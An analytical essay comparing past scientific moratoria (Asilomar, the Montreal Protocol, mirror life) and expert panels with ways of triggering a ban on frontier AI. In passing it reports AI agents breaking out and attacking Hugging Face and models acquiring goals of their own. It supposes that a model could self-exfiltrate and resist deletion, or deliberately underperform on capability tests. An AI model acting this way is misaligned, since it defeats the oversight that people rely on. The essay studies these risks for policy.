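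That meeting led to a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. Berg and his colleagues also asked for an international meeting early the next year, and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

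The letter annoyed many scientists. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, thought it was pompous, and a word missing from the version in *Nature* made it look as though his long-running research had been banned. Still, Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) says that everyone observed the moratorium. Berg is not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

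It probably helped that the request covered only a narrow set of experiments for less than a year, and that it came from people who were giving up their own work.

### The vote at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the moratorium. Berg chose the final guest list. About 90 of the guests were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries.

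The conference participants disagreed widely about the danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. The virologist Andrew Lewis wanted tighter rules than the rest of his working group. Science for the People, an activist organisation, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed it.

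On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts and government agencies might hold scientists responsible for accidents. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and Berg asked for a show of hands on it at lunchtime the next day. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson.

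If everybody voted, about 97% were in favour, enough to meet almost any threshold for agreement. But nobody reported a count of the hands in favour, and one opponent, Stanley Cohen, complained that he was being asked to support wording he had not seen. The participants had also agreed on how to proceed, not on the probability of disaster. People could vote for the statement because it let the work restart, if they thought the risk was tiny, or because it required precautions, if they thought the risk was large.

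Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, replaced the moratorium with four levels of containment:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are small and easy to assess | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
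| Moderate | Might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Could cause severe disease or damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

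The rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976 included a grade of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. This would protect people even if a careless researcher spilled some. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size. About 100,000 would survive a spill of 10 litres, so the volume mattered as well as the strain.

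### How the DNA rules were loosened

A voluntary agreement had been enough for a short pause. But by 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time. NIH's rules had more force because NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for work they funded. Most companies followed them voluntarily, and none of the bills introduced in Congress became law.

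The rules needed changing within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. A workshop in 1977 reviewed the evidence and largely dismissed that danger. But NIH had no written procedure for revising the rules, and the new version took effect only in January 1979, after hearings, lawsuits and 170 letters of comment.

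From then on anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public, and the director made the final decision. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that NIH lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted research using K-12, the strain in about 80% of studies. In 1982 the committee considered making the rules voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

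Berg and Singer also concede that the scientists who saw no danger were right. After 30 years and hundreds of millions of experiments, Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. Someone who opposes limits on AI could fairly call the episode a false alarm.

Fredrickson thinks it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what people learned later. He seems right to me about the moratorium, which delayed some experiments by seven months, but less so about the first rules, which took two and a half years to change.

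### Ozone: a treaty that began with half measures

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

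Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second reaction, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists soon accepted the basic chemistry but disagreed about how much ozone would disappear. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A law that banned CFCs whenever the expected loss was above 5% would have applied in 1979 and lapsed in 1984. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third or more. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds.

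Experts overestimated the danger from recombinant DNA and, just before the ozone hole was discovered, underestimated the danger from CFCs. A government that waits for their best estimate to settle may still rely on one that is too high or too low.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, based on the theory alone. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, shifting winds or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the hole had not driven the talks. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and their measurements showed that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) was high, which made chlorine by far the best explanation.

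The treaty then tightened quickly. These were the limits on the main CFCs in industrialised countries:

| Agreed | Required cut | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% | 1998–99 |
| London, 1990 | 100% | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% | 1996 |

Halving production would not have solved the problem. Suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC, 1 unit breaks down each year and factories add 5. The total grows by 4 units a year. If factories halve their emissions to 2.5 units, the total still grows by 1.5 units a year. It stops growing only when they cut emissions by 80%, to 1 unit. The 1987 treaty was valuable mainly because it gave governments a way to make further cuts.

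The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the science at least every four years. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, if the countries in favour accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals. The change then bound every member without new ratification. MIRI's draft AI treaty would instead give the United States and China each a veto over permanent changes to its compute limits.

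The availability of substitutes for CFCs mattered as much as evidence of harm. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if there was a market for them. It had also promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. When three senators reminded DuPont of this promise in early March 1988, it refused to stop. Later that month a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

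The company kept its promise, but only after governments had agreed to halve its CFC market. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

### Mirror life: stopping something before it exists

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite of each.

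In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build one. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes with molecules that have to fit them, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium.
2. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and predators might be unable to digest it, so little would keep its numbers down.
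3. It could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness and a mirror bacterium that photosynthesised could make its own.
4. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it once it had spread.

The third step is probably the easiest to doubt. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to compete, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists examined this in a technical report of about 300 pages and concluded that a mirror bacterium could probably find enough to eat, but they acknowledged the uncertainty. Biologists can't safely test the whole argument, but they can safely test parts of it by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce.

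The warning was taken seriously partly because of who signed it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up. Experts on immunity, plant disease and ecology also signed. The people who wrote the first DNA rules had consulted such experts too little.

They asked that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence shows that such organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not say what share of scientists would have to find the evidence compelling. They would allow research on mirror molecules to continue, since those might make long-lasting drugs.

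At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists debated where a ban on mirror-life research should begin. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins, which would be useful for drug research but is also one of the main parts needed to build a mirror cell. Banning only the finished cell would allow researchers to get very close to making one, but extending the ban to the ribosome would sacrifice some medical benefits. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence must also decide how far below it to set the limit.

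As of 2026, nobody has announced a mirror cell, and no treaty specifically forbids one. The restriction depends on scientists and their funders. It has been easy to keep so far because the 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. It will be harder once a well-funded laboratory could build one in a year.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

People sometimes cite the Asilomar conference as a case of scientists spotting a danger early and dealing with it. Katja Grace studied it for possible lessons about AI in MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting at the same site that produced a set of AI principles in 2017. However, the circumstances of the original conference were quite different from those of AI.

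| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | CFCs, 1987 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Scientists in many laboratories | A few dozen producers | A handful of research groups | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Money at stake | Little yet | Moderate | Very little | Enormous |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | New chemicals | Mirror molecules without mirror cells | Narrower AI, for some uses |
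| Ease of detection | Poor, but scientists publish | Good | Poor, but few people have the skills | Fair for large training runs, poor for algorithms |
| Visible harm first | No | Yes, with a disputed cause | No | Some, with a disputed cause |

The small number of frontier companies is encouraging. An agreement among them would need fewer signatures than Asilomar or Montreal did.

Commercial interests are a much bigger obstacle. Berg doubted that another conference like Asilomar could settle later disputes, because economic interests and moral conflicts had become entrenched, whereas the scientists in 1975 acted before any lasting opposition had formed. He may have slightly understated the commercial pressure in the 1970s, since *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes tension between safety and commercial ambitions even then. But no company's survival depended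 on the two types of experiment listed in the 1974 letter. Under a global ban, OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike DuPont, would be giving up their main business.

AI also has no funder in NIH's position. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so to restrict them a government would need legislation or control over something else they depend on, such as chips.

If superintelligence were illegal, a hospital that wants help reading scans could use a narrow system and lose little, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage would have no comparable substitute. Still, DuPont's history suggests that a credible limit can create demand for alternatives, and a limit on general-purpose AI might push investors towards narrower tools.

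Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs, but this can take years. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Inspectors enforcing a ban on AI could monitor large clusters of chips, but no similar measurement would reveal better algorithms.

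The precedents also show that a restriction can begin before anyone has been hurt. Visible damage helped turn a partial cut in CFCs into a complete one, and governments had time to respond because ozone was disappearing over decades and would slowly recover. After a loss of control over superintelligence, governments would have no chance to tighten the rules. Supporters of an AI ban can therefore learn more from the restriction on mirror life than from the Montreal Protocol, although the mirror-life restriction is also the least tested of the three precedents.

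Everyone can see that the July attack on Hugging Face happened, but experts disagree about why, as they once did about the ozone hole. Yann LeCun blames this year's incidents on engineering failures, while Amodei sees a failure of alignment. In 1987, measurements from the aircraft could show whether chlorine or shifting winds explained the ozone hole, because the two explanations predicted different results. Researchers could try something similar by putting agents with different alignment training behind the same weak barriers. Similar breakout rates would favor LeCun's explanation, while rates that depended heavily on the training would favor Amodei's.

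## Scientific panels that could state a consensus

An experiment might show why OpenAI's agents broke out in July, but a government would still need somebody to tell it what scientists in general conclude from it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988, has the longest record of doing this for a danger to the whole world. The scientists who write its reports assess published research instead of doing new research for the panel.

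### How the IPCC words a finding

IPCC authors describe their certainty on two separate scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
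| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. It reflects how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree (low, medium or high). Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. She might also guess 50% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with low confidence.

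The IPCC needed common rules because its three working groups had been expressing uncertainty differently. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), one mostly used likelihood and another mixed likelihood with confidence.

The likelihood scale would work badly for AI. A panel could truthfully call a 5% chance of human extinction "very unlikely", and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1% and one in a billion. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to give numbers for improbable disasters where they can, and an AI panel would have to give such numbers.

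But the same guidance might stop the panel from giving a number. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report just that, without a level of confidence. Experts have limited evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they disagree about it. If the panel gave no number, a law that banned AI above a 1% risk would have no official estimate to trigger it.

A panel could state narrower findings with much more confidence. Investigators have documented AI agents breaking their safety instructions, for example, and under the guidance, authors can state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

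### Approval by governments

Each IPCC report has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates go through line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments accept the chapters themselves without negotiating each sentence. The process is tedious, but afterwards no government can easily claim that it never accepted the science.

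It also lets a single delegation hold up a sentence. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped write the 2014 report, complained that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of a section on international cooperation because at least one government objected to each deleted passage.

The IPCC is also slow. Its sixth round of reports took about eight years. In 2001 it said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It moved to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. The evidence improved over those 20 years, so government approval explains only part of the delay. Scientists can also be cautious on their own. In 2007 the IPCC's scientists left a possible acceleration of ice flow out of their main sea-level projections because they couldn't model it well.

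Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 without waiting for certainty. In 1990, the IPCC had said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was probably at least a decade away. However, the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

An AI panel that took several years over each assessment, as the IPCC does, would be too slow to be useful. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, doubles about every four months. If governments also had to approve the panel's summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC, the United States and China would have to accept every sentence about their own companies.

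### The International AI Safety Report

Thirty countries commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who published the first edition in January 2025. They added a "Key Update" that October, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. The experts decide the report's content, though OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were among the reviewers of the second edition.

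Where experts disagree, the report describes their views. Its first edition said that some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so bad. This is accurate, but lawmakers would need to know how many experts hold each view and what probability the third group means by "modest".

### The UN's scientific panel

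The UN created a second body in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), it has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects when they see fit, but cannot cover military AI.

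The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote, but its appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 was not unanimous. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Inquirer Plus reports that an American delegate also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, from more than 2,600 candidates.

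The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, after about three months of work. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the leading developers set their own risk thresholds with no outside verification.

The members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report, presumably meaning that they were not unanimous. No member had to endorse every point, and the statement doesn't give the number who accepted each finding. The members also listed questions that no one can yet answer from the evidence, including how much AI raises the chance of a deliberately created pandemic. A regulator would need to know this to apply a risk threshold.

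On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, about the July attack on Hugging Face. The brief appeared only ten weeks after the attack, partly because no government had to approve it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

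The brief allows for both of the usual explanations of the attack. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to Yann LeCun's view. Its graver concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the reasoning behind this concern, which is that a system that errs through ignorance usually gets safer as it becomes more competent, while one with a bad goal gets better at pursuing it. It is unclear how many of the 40 members put most of the blame on training.

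Speaking for themselves, the panel's two co-chairs have gone further than the panel. Maria Ressa said the risks to societies and the human species are already "too high", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), and Bengio told the UN Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent." Readers could easily mistake these statements for findings of the panel. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN panel relies on the 2026 edition for several of its points. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups.

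### Could either body recommend a ban?

The *International AI Safety Report* leaves policy recommendations to others, and the UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". UN India's *AI explained* calls the panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory".

Either body could still matter a great deal to a ban. If the UN panel reported that 30 of its 40 members put some risk above 1%, a law passed beforehand could make that finding trigger a prohibition. Legislators would have set the limit, leaving the panel only to estimate the risk. But the members would know the effect their estimates would have, and some might adjust them.

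The exclusion of military AI is harder to work around, because a panel barred from considering armed forces racing to build superintelligence can't estimate the whole risk.

### What leaders said at the UN in September 2026

The brief came out at the start of the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, where governments would still have to decide whether to restrict anything.

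Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" the next day. President Trump told the same gathering that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports.

On 23 September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei wanted common standards for testing models, an international system for reporting serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise.

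In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute that pacing and coordination were welcome but not enough. He wanted every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

Most of these leaders agreed that AI needs some oversight. The Americans were prepared to share best practices, but that is much less than letting an international panel's finding bind their companies.

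### Scoring the experts

A panel that states a probability needs a better method than prolonged discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion. The organisers at Asilomar did nearly the opposite when they asked for a show of hands.

Roger Cooke, an American mathematician working at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that also tests the experts. Alongside the real questions, they answer others whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. If she is well calibrated,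 then over 20 questions the truth should fall in the four resulting bands about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The organisers measure how far her results depart from that pattern with

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. Her score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck.

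| Expert | True answers in the four bands | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Experts also earn credit for narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. The organisers combine the two scores into a weight for each expert.

Climate scientists have used this method where the IPCC's models were weak. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used it with 22 ice-sheet experts and concluded that sea level could plausibly rise by more than two metres by 2100 if emissions stayed high. In 2013 the IPCC had given a likely range of about half a metre to one metre.

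How a panel weights its experts' estimates can decide whether a ban takes effect. Suppose three experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%, 5% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is 11.8%. If the panel instead gives them weights of 60%, 30% and 10% based on their test scores, the average falls to 4.8%. A law that imposes a ban when the risk exceeds 5% would take effect under the first average but not the second.

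This makes the choice of test questions very important, and there are no good ones for AI. Organisers could ask for METR's next measurement or the number of serious incidents in the coming year, but skill at those questions may not carry over to predicting an event that has never happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, most of the sceptics, whose median estimate was 0.12%, were forecasters with excellent records. Scoring would probably have favoured them. That may be right, but twenty questions about next year can't show that they are better at judging an unprecedented event.

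### Voting with two thresholds

A panel could vote under a rule that sets both a risk threshold and an agreement threshold, instead of averaging its members' estimates. For example, a law might restrict an activity if at least two-thirds of a 40-member panel, or 27 members, put its risk above 1%. Officials could rank the 40 estimates from highest to lowest and check whether the 27th is above 1%.

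This makes exaggeration much less useful than with an average. A member who thinks the risk is 20% gains nothing by claiming 80%, because she is already above the threshold. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.8% but wants a ban can still write 1.1%, so the rule reduces dishonesty only among people far from the threshold.

The agreement threshold determines which panel member's estimate is decisive. On a panel of 40, that is the 21st-highest estimate under a simple majority and the 36th-highest under a nine-tenths rule.

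The question also has to specify the event, the period and what people do in the meantime. Members who assume strong safeguards will answer "What is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe?" differently from members who assume none.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could also agree on a specific observation that would trigger a specific restriction. This lets them commit before they know which company will suffer, and they don't need to agree on today's risk.

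A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, and accepts that anything above 1% is intolerable, can calculate how strong that evidence would have to be. Her odds would have to rise from about 0.0012 to 0.0101, so the observation would have to be about 8.4 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. An AI secretly copying itself onto outside computers and resisting deletion might meet that threshold, but an AI failing a routine test would fall far short of it.

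The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had trouble finding observations that would lead the two sides to agree on the risk. But a trigger for restriction requires less agreement, because a sceptic whose estimate of the risk rises from 0.12% to 1.1% can support the restriction while still disagreeing with someone who puts it at 20%.

### One rule, and how it could fail

A hypothetical treaty could combine a trigger with a vote:

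1. If an AI agent breaks into computers outside its developer's control, no company may train a more capable model for 90 days.
2. During that time, 40 panel members privately estimate the chance that such models cause an existential catastrophe within ten years if work resumes under existing safeguards.
3. If at least 27 put it above 1%, the stop continues, and the panel votes again every six months.
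4. The stop ends whenever fewer than 27 do so, which leaves the burden of proof with the people who want it to continue.

The attack on Hugging Face would have triggered this rule in July, without anyone first having to decide whether bad training or bad security was to blame. The initial stop would have lasted until October, and the UN panel's brief would have arrived in time to inform the vote. The UN panel couldn't hold such a vote today, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. The General Assembly could consider changing that mandate in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel.

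The choice of members could easily decide the result. Suppose 70% of all qualified experts put the risk above 1%, which is more than the rule requires. A panel of 40 drawn from them at random would have fewer than 27 members who held that view about three times in ten. If only 60% of experts held it, which is less than the rule requires, a random panel would still have at least 27 about one time in five. A government that influenced a few appointments could shift the result far more than chance would.

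Even when members are selected honestly, the UN's nationality limit involves a trade-off. At most four of the panel's 40 members can be American or Chinese, although companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading models. The limit prevents the two countries from dominating the panel, but it also excludes many of the people who know the technology best.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove than to disclose. Before the UN panel had met, Ukraine raised one over an expert Russia had nominated. In the hypothetical vote, suppose 30 members believe the risk is above 1%, but four of them advise AI companies and report estimates just below that. The count drops to 26 and the stop ends. If those four had to stand aside, the result would depend on whether the votes were counted against the full panel or only the 36 members who remain. The 26 votes are 65% of the full panel, which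 is too few, but 72% of the remaining members. A treaty should settle this beforehand and apply the same rule to members whose income comes from campaigning against AI.

The most serious problem is what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late. If the first successful break-in is also the catastrophe, a ban triggered by a break-in would not prevent it. The treaty would therefore also need a trigger based on what models can do, and it would have to treat a company's refusal to allow testing as if the model had crossed the threshold. Even then, a model that recognised the test could deliberately do badly.

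The trigger also has to be lower than the dangerous level, because capabilities keep rising while people test, argue and vote. If the delay is L months and the measured capability doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than

dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose models become dangerous at a METR time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. That figure is invented, but it shows what delay does when horizons double every four months:

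| Procedure | Delay | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, then an automatic stop | 2 months | 113 hours |
| Testing, then a stop only after a 90-day vote | 5 months | 67 hours |
| A finding in an annual report | 12 months | 20 hours |

By November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take a person about a week. If 160-hour tasks were the dangerous level, a government could still use either of the faster procedures, but a government that relied on an annual report should already have stopped.
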